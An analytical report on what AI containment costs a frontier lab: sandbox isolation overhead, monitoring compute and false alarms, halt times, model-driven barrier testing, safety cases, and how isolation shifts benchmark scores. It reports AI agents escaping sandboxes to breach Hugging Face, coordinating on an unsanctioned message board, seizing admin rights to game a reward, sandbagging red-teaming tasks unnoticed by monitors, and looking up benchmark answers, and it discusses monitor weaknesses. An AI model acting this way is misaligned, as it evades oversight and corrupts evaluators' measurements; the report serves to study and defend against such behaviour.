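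Most of a rollout is not spent on such operations, because the agent also has to wait for the model to generate text. If a fraction *f* of the original time goes to running code in the sandbox, and stronger isolation makes that code take *s* times as long, the whole rollout takes 1 + *f*(*s* − 1) times as long:

| Share of rollout spent running code | Extra time if code takes 1.1 times as long | Extra time if code takes 2.2 times as long |
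|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 20% | 2% | 24% |
| 50% | 5% | 60% |

The factor of 1.1 is an illustration. The factor of 2.2 was measured for simple kernel requests and is used here as a pessimistic case, since few programs only make such requests. OpenAI has not given either fraction for its own rollouts.

A lab can keep its expensive AI chips busy during longer rollouts by running enough of them at once, so that the chips generate text for one agent while another waits for its sandbox. The lab then pays mainly for more ordinary processors and memory, which are cheaper. But in RL training that waits for a whole batch of rollouts to finish before updating the model, the slowest sandbox can delay the update. If each of 1,000 sandboxes has a 0.1% chance of stalling, the chance that at least one stalls is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Engineers can solve this by setting time limits or letting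 training continue without the unfinished rollouts, but doing so takes engineering time.

Compatibility problems are harder to measure. Software that relies on an unusual kernel function may fail under gVisor, which has to imitate that function. A microVM runs a real Linux kernel and usually handles such software better, but it needs suitable hardware support, and giving it access to a GPU takes more work than it does for a container. Dealing with one incompatible program in a collection of several thousand tasks can take an engineer longer than all the extra start-up time combined.

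OpenAI's technical report mentions a parent virtual machine beneath the sandboxes in the July tests, so those tests already had some virtualisation overhead. The additional overhead depends partly on how many sandboxes used to share one virtual machine and how many share one now, and neither number is public.

### How much working time the extra steps could take

The machine overhead looks manageable for long rollouts. How much time researchers lose is less certain. OpenAI acknowledged delays but didn't estimate the lost hours or productivity. Small daily delays could add up to a large loss. A researcher who loses about 18 minutes of every eight-hour day to access requests, missing packages and confusing network errors would lose as much time in a year as in a two-week pause.

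Eighteen minutes seems plausible for a bad day but high for a daily average. Many days involve reading, writing or analysing results, which the new controls barely affect. People also find workarounds and share them, so the average should fall after the first few weeks. My guess is that once the tools are mature, most researchers will lose less than eighteen minutes a day, and those who build new environments will lose considerably more.

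A researcher waiting for an approval can do other work, but the experiment still finishes later. Suppose an experiment normally takes two working days, and one in ten needs an approval that takes another day. The average experiment then takes 2.1 days, or 5% longer. If the approval takes a working week, the average rises to 2.5 days, or 25% longer. Researchers with several experiments under way would lose less, but the example suggests that how long approvals take matters more than whether they are required.

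Slow approvals could also change which experiments people choose. A researcher may drop a speculative idea that needs an unusual dataset and pursue one that works with the data already available. No log would record the abandoned experiment, and a lab that measured only the time between submitting and finishing a job would conclude that its system was running well. Nobody knows how often this happens.

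### The case that full isolation is impractical

In autumn 2026, two people with experience of OpenAI argued that sealing off frontier research is far harder than outsiders suppose. The first is a security engineer at the company who posts anonymously on X, and whose role OpenAI has confirmed. In September he complained that nearly everything he posted drew comments asking why OpenAI couldn't "just unplug the model from the internet". Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch story, quotes and summarises his answer. He said that training runs need many resources and tools from many domains, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments, and he concluded that a sandbox alone does not solve the problem.

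He argues that securing one fixed environment is a bounded task, but researchers use many tools that keep changing. Each new tool may need another connection, and each change can undo an earlier check. Central approval also takes a lot of staff time when there are many researchers. If 2,000 researchers each made one request a week and each request took 15 minutes to review, the reviews would take 500 hours a week, or about a dozen full-time staff. A lab of OpenAI's size can afford that, but it would have more trouble if the requests took days to assess, or if most of them needed one of the few engineers who understand the whole network.

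In Shao's *AI agents are going rogue* (Fortune, 16 October 2026), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that if a company cut its AI data centres off from the internet, its research teams would more or less have to work inside them, whether in Iowa or abroad. He called this a lot of overhead and doubted that the safety benefits would justify "just how large a tax" it would be for a company acting alone.

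A week later OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without internet access. The TechCrunch story calls the decision notable because lab employees had insisted that such isolation was nearly impossible, which overstates what both men said. The engineer is quoted as saying that isolation is not easy, and OpenAI's experience supports him, since the company adopted its new arrangement only after months of engineering and two long pauses.

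Adler's estimate of the overhead is for a lab that cuts its whole data centre off from outside networks, so that nobody can work from an ordinary office. OpenAI has adopted a version of a less strict arrangement, which keeps the model's sandbox off the internet but lets researchers control the experiment remotely over a protected connection. Its researchers do not have to move to the data centre, so OpenAI's decision does not show whether Adler's estimate is right.

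Even if a lab completely separated its machines from the public internet, researchers might not have to sit next to them, because a private line could connect the data centre to a secure office. The office would then be part of the sealed network, and any computer there that was also connected to the internet could provide a way around the barrier. OpenAI now restricts private network links, along with other alternative paths. Adler's picture of researchers living in data centres may therefore be too literal, but he is right that they would lose much of the convenience of remote work, or at least need separate computers for the sealed network and everything else.

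In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND considered similar trade-offs for a different threat, the theft of model weights (Nevo and colleagues, 2024). The report sets out five security levels, the highest of which is intended to withstand the most capable states. A lab that pursued the highest level would probably bear many of the burdens that Adler describes, whether or not it also wanted to contain its own models. Some of those burdens would come from restrictions on employees and visitors, though, and so would not count as part of the burden of containment.

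Adler's point about acting alone is now somewhat weaker. Constantin reports that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI announced its rule for training. The policies cover different work, but both companies now have to supply offline material where they could once have used the live web. This takes just as much work, but it puts each company at less of a competitive disadvantage because the other has to do it too.

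OpenAI's main answer to the problem of variety was to build a large offline substitute, which Ammon News describes as "a vast set of indexed and cached web content" for its models to use. This moves much of the labour from individual researchers to a central team. If the collection covers most of what agents need, thousands of researchers can use it without arranging their own data, so the engineer's large number of users becomes an advantage. Researchers whose experiments need something outside the collection are left with the most extra work.

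It is too early to tell how well offline training works in daily use. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, which shows that offline training is feasible for at least some important workloads. That doesn't show how many experiments researchers had to redesign or give up, or whether the ones that resumed ran as quickly as before.

OpenAI has not fully isolated its tests. Constantin reports that they still need some outside connections to run and to let staff monitor them. The company plans to keep the ban on live internet access until it has better safeguards, so researchers may eventually regain some convenience, but it has set no date for lifting the ban.

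## Computing power and staff time spent on monitoring and on testing the barriers

Unlike sealed sandboxes, which mostly take up researchers' time, monitoring mostly uses computing power. It is also the only part of containment for which OpenAI has published an ongoing overhead, roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored.

### How the monitoring works and what it covers

The system works in stages because examining every rollout closely would take too much computing power. The small detectors that run on every token should add little computation, because they use numbers the model already computes. The automated investigators that handle suspicious cases use far more. OpenAI says these investigators check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

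OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a possible problem. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An hour could therefore pass between detection and the pause, though pages presumably go out faster. In June, staff investigated an alert and let the run continue, but under the new rule they are expected to pause a run if they can't rule out a problem.

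The requirement applies to all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August OpenAI extended it to all other inference with Astra that involves tools. OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on staff use of frontier models and on frontier RL runs, so many evaluations ran unmonitored. According to its technical report, OpenAI eventually aims to monitor every workload that connects a model to tools, so the monitored share of its computing is likely to grow.

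### What a 20% overhead does to a fixed budget

Suppose a lab has a fixed computing budget and spends a share *s* of it on inference that now needs monitoring. If monitoring adds a 20% overhead to that inference, the same work would require 1 + 0.2*s* times the budget, so the lab has to scale its work down to 1/(1 + 0.2*s*) of what it did before.

If the whole budget goes to monitored inference (*s* = 1), the lab can run 17% fewer rollouts (1 − 1/1.2). If half does, it can run 9% fewer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* equates the 20% overhead with a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. That is too high, because monitoring would take only a sixth (0.2/1.2) of a cluster that ran nothing except monitored inference.

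OpenAI has not said how widely the overhead ranges between workloads. The 10% and 40% columns below are invented to show how much this could matter:

| Share of budget spent on monitored inference | Output lost at 10% overhead | Output lost at 20% overhead | Output lost at 40% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| 100% | 9% | 17% | 29% |

Losing 17% of output over a year equals losing about 61 days, and losing 9% equals losing about 33. Both exceed the 25 days of OpenAI's two main training pauses. So monitoring may take away more rollouts than the pauses did, although nobody outside OpenAI knows the value of *s*.

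For the company as a whole, *s* must be well below 1. An RL run uses computing power to update the model as well as to generate rollouts. If rollouts took 60% of a run's computing power (an invented figure), monitoring would cut the run's output by 11%. Pretraining and customer products lower *s* further. The Next Web reports that in August, before Astra's release, a spokesperson described the cost as reflecting internal research. OpenAI's rule for Astra covers all inference with tools. If the same monitoring now runs on customers' sessions, some of the cost has moved from research to products.

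Press reports differ on who will pay. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) suggested that the overhead could raise prices in the long term, while eWeek reported a spokesperson saying that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers. If OpenAI keeps to that, the money has to come from its margins or from other research.

Only part of the 20% should be counted as containment, though. OpenAI was already monitoring some of these workloads before July. The monitoring also covers cheating on tasks, which a lab would want to catch even if its sandboxes were perfect. In one training task, for example, an agent was rewarded for copying a hidden reference program that it was supposed to recreate. A lab that catches such rollouts early avoids using computing power to teach its model to cheat.

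A lab that has to give up 9% of its rollouts will probably also lose less than 9% of its progress, because it will try to cut the least informative ones, such as repeated attempts at tasks the model already solves every time.

### Why the overhead varies

The staged design may explain why some jobs take more compute to monitor than others. Let *d* be the compute used by the detectors as a share of the monitored inference, *e* the fraction of rollouts they escalate, and *k* the compute used to investigate a rollout relative to generating it. If rollouts are of similar size, the overhead is *d* + *ek*. With invented values of 2% for *d*, 6% for *e* and 3 for *k*, the overhead is 2% + 18% = 20%. If the detectors escalated 12% of rollouts instead, it would be 38%.

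A hacking evaluation probably triggers more escalations than a spreadsheet exercise, because the agent's assigned work resembles an attack. The lab could save computing power by making the detectors less sensitive, but the detectors would miss more real problems. It could also shorten the investigations, which would leave more doubtful cases for staff to settle.

### How false alarms turn into lost run time

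The 20% covers only computing power, not the time a run spends paused because staff could not dismiss a false alarm quickly enough. OpenAI has not published its false-alarm rate or how long its staff take to clear an alarm, so all the figures in this example are invented.

A training run produces 100,000 rollouts a day. Staff clear 80% of false pages within 30 minutes, while the run continues. They pause the run for the other 20%, and each pause lasts either two or six hours:

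| False pages | Pages per week | Run time lost with two-hour pauses | Run time lost with six-hour pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million rollouts | 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 per 100,000 rollouts | 7 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 1 per 10,000 rollouts | 70 | 17% | 50% |

In the worst case, monitoring that handles 99.99% of harmless rollouts correctly still keeps the run paused half the time, assuming the pauses don't overlap. No lab would tolerate this for long. It would raise the threshold for paging staff, or tired staff would start checking alarms less carefully before dismissing them. A lab can therefore enforce a strict pause rule on a large run only if false alarms are extremely rare.

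OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations selectively, by workload, type of agent or task, which would reduce the loss from each pause. If staff can stop only the tenth of a run that triggered the alarm, the loss in the table falls by about nine tenths, unless the remaining work depends on the part they stopped.

Each page also interrupts three teams. If one person from each spends half an hour on it, seven false pages a week take up about ten and a half working hours. Keeping people available takes more time. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock requires at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and three such posts require about 13. OpenAI pages people, who need not be at a desk, which saves on salaries but means waking researchers who have experiments to run the next day. The company is also working on a system that ends evaluations if nobody answers a page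 promptly. The lab could then lose an evaluation because a responder slept through a false alarm.

### From alert to halt

On July 19, the decisive alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. According to OpenAI's timeline, responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In September, the monitoring and the human reviewers reacted within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the model kept running for another two and a half hours. If the September alert fell under the 30-minute rule, the run lasted about five times as long as the rule allows.

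In November, OpenAI gave 35 seconds as the time for stopping a research job's output. That figure can't be compared directly with the delays in July and September, because it counts only the time after someone gives the order. In July, responders first had to connect the alert to the evaluation, which a faster shutdown would not have helped them do. In September, the shutdown itself had failed, so a working one could have saved most of the two and a half hours.

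The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI's training also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff then don't have the half hour in which they could otherwise keep a false alarm from stopping a run. However, an internet connection should be easier to recognise than suspicious reasoning, so these stops may rarely be mistaken.

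The amount of work lost in a sudden halt depends on how often the job saves its state. A job that saves every hour loses half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. OpenAI has not published how much engineering work the halt system requires. The September failure is a reason to test the system regularly, and a realistic test involves stopping real jobs.

### Using models to test the barriers

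Before resuming frontier training in October, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the environments meant to contain them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. The models included GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which OpenAI had not yet released, and an internal frontier model.

If 30,000 agents used five million tokens each, they would consume 150 billion tokens. The ExploitGym experiments behind the July incident were roughly that large, so the barrier tests may have used about as much inference as a large round of the hacking evaluations.

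At hypothetical prices of $1 and $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $300,000 and $3 million. Both sums are below the $4 million to $15 million that experts gave Fortune as the cost of the computing used to investigate the July hack. Testing could pay for itself if it prevents even one such investigation every few years and a lab doesn't have to repeat the full exercise too often.

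OpenAI will have to repeat some of its barrier testing. According to 机器之心, it will now include high-compute attacks on the barriers in its safety argument for future frontier RL training and evaluations. The company is also moving towards continuous testing by agents, since new software or a changed network rule can open a gap that earlier tests could not have found. In November, OpenAI announced in *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI* that its own teams and researchers from the security firm Cathedral would also use its models to look for weaknesses.

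After testers find a possible flaw, someone has to confirm and repair it. The PHP Foundation, which supports a widely used programming language, offers a rough comparison. 机器之心 reports that from 1 July to mid-October the foundation's team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. That is about seven discarded reports for every confirmed flaw. The figures do not show which reports AI generated, so the ratio does not measure how accurate AI testers are. Reports from OpenAI's testers should also be easier to check, because an agent can prove that it crossed a barrier by bringing back a planted test file.

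A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a flaw. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw on each independent attempt. The lab then needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it. If the agent makes only half the effort and its chance per attempt falls to 0.5%, the lab needs about 600.

OpenAI has reason to worry that its models may not try their hardest in tests. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed on AI safety research tasks, including simulated attacks, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The finding may not apply to the specialised Cyber model that took part in the barrier tests. But if a model avoids a whole class of attack, repeating the test with the same model won't fix the problem, however many tokens the lab uses.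 The lab would need a different model or human testers, and both cost more than another batch of rollouts.

### Safety cases and reviews

OpenAI also wants staff to argue in writing that a run is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's September guidelines apply the idea earlier, when staff decide whether to continue a frontier RL run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, so the paperwork may for now be lighter than a full safety case would require.

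There is no published figure for the staff time involved. Suppose, for illustration, that five people need two weeks to prepare each case and the lab starts twelve frontier runs a year. That makes 120 person-weeks, or fewer than three full-time staff, a very small share of a lab with thousands of researchers.

The delay could matter much more than the labour. If each of those runs had to wait three days for a decision, the delays would total 36 days a year. Reviewers could avoid most of this by examining the evidence while the previous run is finishing. They could do less of this when the safety case depends on the latest version of the model, or when an incident during a run has to be investigated. OpenAI is setting thresholds for when misbehaviour during RL requires immediate containment, a correction during training or a correction before the next run. The number of serious incidents may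 therefore affect the delay more than the length of the safety case does.

OpenAI also reviews models before they move from research to use by its own staff, and again before public release. The first review matters more for research speed, because researchers can't use a new model to speed up their work until it has passed. A slow release review mostly delays customers' access. Some of this review work predates the July incident, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, already assessed frontier models and their safeguards.

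Some of the evidence in a safety case also comes from work the lab has already done, since it can include results from the barrier tests and records from the monitoring. Adding up all the computing power and staff time spent on the safety case, the tests and the monitoring would therefore count some work twice.

### Exchanging isolation for monitoring

A lab could make up for some of this computing power and staff time by loosening its network limits as its monitoring improves. Researchers would spend less time preparing offline data and requesting access, but the lab would use more computing power on monitoring and handle more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what the lab is short of. A lab with plenty of chips and overworked engineers would gain more than one that already turns customers away for lack of chips, as OpenAI did in September.

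The July incident is the best evidence that monitoring can partly replace isolation. OpenAI says that its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken an hour to respond, they would have had plenty of time to stop the runs. In the actual incident, OpenAI raised its decisive alert about eight days after the breach began.

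But OpenAI developed the current system knowing what had happened in July, so success on that case is weaker evidence than success on an unfamiliar one. The company's replay of earlier sessions with its long-running model has the same limitation. Paging staff also helps only if they act, and before July they had let a suspicious run continue.

Even in OpenAI's account, monitoring might not have kept the agents off the internet. They first got out on 8 July and began extracting data from Hugging Face on 11 July, so an alert to staff more than a day before the breach could still have come two days after the agents reached the internet. OpenAI refers to catching the "initial relevant activity", which suggests an earlier alert, but does not give a time.

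The exchange therefore makes most sense when harm builds up slowly. Monitoring that responds in 15 minutes can interrupt an intrusion that takes three days, but an agent with open internet access can send a damaging command in a second. A lab could require another model to approve risky commands before they run. OpenAI offers customers such a system for its coding product, and in preliminary experiments the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July rollouts it examined. However, ten six-second reviews would lengthen a one-hour rollout by 1.7% and a six-minute rollout by 17%.

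The quality of monitoring may also change from one model to the next. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Astra's system card, the safety document published with it, reports a substantial decline in how well the model's written reasoning can be monitored. Detectors that read internal activity and investigators that examine actions may make up for some of this, possibly by using more computing power. According to 机器之心, METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, as it stood in July and August, that could have left hundreds of recent actions unreviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected production safeguards, but the evaluators did not check the fixes.

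So far OpenAI has mostly added monitoring on top of isolation. Its August controls for Astra combined isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and additional monitoring. After the September incident it tightened the network limits again, so researchers currently bear the burden of both isolation and monitoring.

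## How isolation changes test scores

Isolation takes time and computing power, and it can also lower a test score or keep it from being inflated. Simple arithmetic shows how large each effect on scores can be.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Suppose a model would pass a share *p* of a benchmark's tasks if every task worked and the model did all the work itself. If isolation breaks a share *b* of the tasks by removing something they need, the model can pass only those that still work, and the lab measures a pass rate of (1 − *b*)*p*. If *p* is 80% and *b* is 5%, the lab measures 76%.

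An open environment causes the opposite error. If the agent can look up answers to a share *c* of the tasks it would otherwise fail, the lab measures a success rate of *p* + *c*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true rate. If *p* is 50% and *c* is 10%, the lab measures 55%.

The first formula assumes that isolation breaks easy and hard tasks equally often. If it breaks only tasks the model would have failed anyway, the score in the first example stays at 80%. If it breaks only tasks the model would have passed, the score drops to 75%.

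Both errors can also distort comparisons between models. If one model has a true success rate of 80% and another has 20%, breaking 5% of the tasks narrows the gap from 60 points to 57. If both models instead look up the answers to a tenth of the tasks they would otherwise fail, the gap narrows to 54, because the weaker model fails more tasks and so gains more. But the gap can widen if the stronger model is much better at finding answers.

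### Blocked files and unsolved tasks

OpenAI's spreadsheet task with the blocked Google Drive files was broken in this sense, because even an agent with perfect spreadsheet skills would have failed it. When OpenAI reviewed the run, it found that the agent had worked on the task at length, then tried and failed to reach the internet through one of the few services available to it. A grader that records only passes and failures gives the same result for a broken task as for a hard one that the agent got wrong.

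Tasks can also be impossible for reasons unrelated to isolation, and the first formula treats them the same way. The ExploitGym benchmark may contain many such tasks. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built it from real vulnerabilities without having a working attack for each one, and they note that some may not be exploitable. If the 198 tasks (out of 898) that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests are all impossible, *b* is 22%, and a model that passes 60% of the benchmark has passed 77% of the possible tasks. If none are impossible, the correct figure is 60%.

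Tasks that no model has solved may still be possible, though, and the number of unsolved tasks has already fallen a long way. In May, the best agent that Wang and colleagues tested solved 157 tasks, and all their runs together solved 239, which left 659. OpenAI's August figure implies that models have now solved 700, so at least 461 of those 659 tasks were possible. Part of the change may be due to scoring, because Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the agent used the intended vulnerability, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it applied the same rule.

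On other benchmarks, unsolved tasks turned out to be broken. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of command-line tasks for agents, repaired 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine relied on outside resources that had since changed, and eight allowed too few computing resources for at least one valid approach. After the repairs, every task had been solved.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case from a benchmark of programming tasks taken from real software projects. One hidden test required an application's name without its ".app" ending, but the instructions never said so. No system solved the task until the instructions mentioned the ending, and then all five did. An unsolved task is therefore worth inspecting, but the lack of a solution is only weak evidence of a flaw and gives little indication of what the flaw might be.

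### How broken tasks invite misbehaviour

Unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but were 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

An agent that finds a legitimate solution submits it and stops. If a task has no legitimate solution, an agent trained to persist runs out of legitimate approaches while it still has the budget to try illegitimate ones. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to take part in the message board and the attack on Hugging Face as tasks got harder and as the agents spent more tokens reasoning. These data can't separate the effect of a task being impossible from the effect of it being hard, because the unsolved tasks presumably include the hardest solvable ones.

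Training can strengthen an agent's habit of probing for workarounds. In one OpenAI training task, the agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. A lab creates the same conditions when it seals a sandbox without changing the tasks.

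The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the same pattern in a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

If a lab closes its network without repairing the tasks that this breaks, its scores fall and more agents have a reason to test the barriers. Containment therefore includes repairing those tasks, though that work is unlikely to appear in a security budget.

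### Memory, time and processor limits

Every sandbox limits an agent's computing resources, and those limits affect scores even if the agent never needs the internet. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) contains the most careful measurement of this effect. Anthropic had noticed that its Terminal-Bench results didn't match the public leaderboard and that infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability, were causing up to 6% of tasks to fail.

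The cause was how Anthropic's computers enforced the benchmark's recommended resources. A container has a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit, and the system kills any container that exceeds its limit. Anthropic had set both to the same value, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that was going well.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from exactly the recommended amount to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the recommended amount to 2.1% at three times the amount, and to 0.5% without a cap. The score rose by 6 percentage points in total, but the increases did not match the drops in errors.

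With up to three times the recommended resources, changes in the score stayed within the noise. Most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway, so the crashes lowered the score by much less than (1 − *b*)*p*. Beyond that point, the error rate fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Fewer crashes can't explain all of that rise, so the extra resources must also have let the agent solve tasks in ways it couldn't before.

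In one task, an agent must produce a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, which uses up a small sandbox's memory before the agent has written any of its own code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. Both approaches can work under a generous memory limit, but a tight one favors the second. The two settings therefore test somewhat different skills, and neither gives the single correct score.

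The effect is smaller when tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic repeated the experiment on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real software, with ten attempts at each. Increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points.

Time limits can understate a strong model's ability while hardly affecting a weaker model's score. Wang and colleagues gave agents two hours per ExploitGym task, and GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on 24%. When the limit was six hours, Mythos Preview was still finding new attacks well after the second hour, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found nearly all of its roughly 15 attacks within 30 minutes.

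A slower sandbox has the same effect as a shorter time limit. In the pessimistic case for an agent that spends a fifth of its time running code, isolation makes each rollout take 24% longer, so a two-hour limit allows only as much work as 97 minutes did before. The lab can fix this by extending the limit, as Terminal-Bench did in its August version. That version allows eight hours for every task, and frontier models now rarely run out of time. But longer attempts use more computing power, and OpenAI's experience suggests they also give an agent stuck on a broken task more time to look for a way around it.

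Anthropic gives no separate figures for processors, but adding more doesn't always help. Dan and colleagues found that when one testing tool was left to choose its own number of parallel workers, it started up to 128 of them on small test files and crashed without running any tests. They capped the number of workers at four. Before that change, a correct solution could have failed because the machine had too many processors.

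All these effects have to be judged against the random variation between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports that, across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version of SWE-bench, a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. A lab that ran a benchmark once before sealing its sandboxes and once afterwards could easily miss a real four-point loss, or mistake random variation for one.

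### Looked-up answers

Many benchmarks consist of problems whose solutions are already public. A coding task may come from a bug that someone fixed years ago, and the fix is still online. An agent that finds the fix can pass without being able to repair the bug.

The first official survey suggested that agents rarely cheated by using the internet. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search old test transcripts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models. They reported in December 2025 that agents had succeeded by finding answers online in 0.3% of attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and by consulting or installing newer versions of the code in 0.1% of attempts at SWE-bench Verified. On a third benchmark, agents succeeded in 4.8% of attempts by crashing the target server instead of exploiting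 the specified flaw. These figures are lower bounds. Blocking internet access would have prevented only the first two kinds of cheating.

In 2026, auditors found far higher rates. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful ones, the agent had retrieved the known fix. Jain works at Cursor, which makes coding tools and its own model, Composer 2.5. He then ran the same tasks in a stricter harness that hid each project's later history and blocked all internet access except to approved package registries. The last column below applies the second formula to his scores, on the assumption that the stricter harness broke no tasks:

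| Benchmark | Model | Open score | Sealed score | Implied *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 52% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 45% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 51% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 27% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 13% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 1% |

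With open access, Opus 4.8 passed about half of the tasks it would have failed when sealed, while Opus 4.6 did almost no better. On the last benchmark, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by about 15 points with open access and 6 when sealed, so most of the apparent progress came from looking things up.

Looking up answers inflates an agent's score by much less than the number of looked-up answers suggests. Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points when Jain sealed the environment. It could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without help. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a frontier model that had copied published solutions on 351 tasks. It still passed 237 of them, about two thirds, when the code-hosting site GitHub was blocked. Subtracting every looked-up answer from a score would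 therefore lower it too much.

Another audit, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), found large differences between models. In runs from before the researchers enforced an offline rule, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials, compared with 4 of 445 for Claude models. The DeepSeek and Qwen agents passed 96% of the trials in which they retrieved the fix and 71% of those in which they never used the network. That 25-point difference isn't a clean measure of inflation, because agents may have searched on different tasks from those they attempted without the network, but the researchers still discarded all the open-network pass rates.

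Benchmarks outside ordinary bug-fixing have the same problem. *DoGBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write software documentation. In 31% of runs of an early version, the agent retrieved the original change that the task was based on, although the designers had disguised the tasks' origins. In another 6%, the agent copied from other agents' earlier work on the same machine, so the designers had to separate the agents from one another as well as from the internet.

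Open access doesn't have to corrupt published results if evaluators catch the cheating. In AISI's hacking tests, all five models tried to cheat at least some of the time, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published capability results. It also says that this checking delays reliable results. A lab that seals its environment therefore recovers some of the time it spent doing so, because its staff have fewer suspicious passes to investigate.

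Sealing the network doesn't stop a model from finding answers inside the sandbox. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's cheating included extracting hidden source code and finding out what a task's hidden tests contained. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

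Published scores often don't come with enough information to judge how isolation affected them. None of the vulnerability-repair benchmarks surveyed in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) blocks internet access at the network level, even though a model with web search can easily find the official repair for a historical bug.

### Checking that tasks can be solved

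The most direct remedy for broken tasks is to run a known solution in the sandbox before any agent tries the task. Dan and colleagues checked that, for each of their 642 final tasks, the reference solution passed and an empty submission failed. The second check catches broken graders that pass every submission. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of video-game programming, also requires that a second correct solution, written differently, passes and that a plausible but faulty one fails.

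These checks help only if the known solution runs under the agent's conditions, with the same network rules, memory and time. Otherwise a task can pass the check because the checker's machine has a library that the agent can't get.

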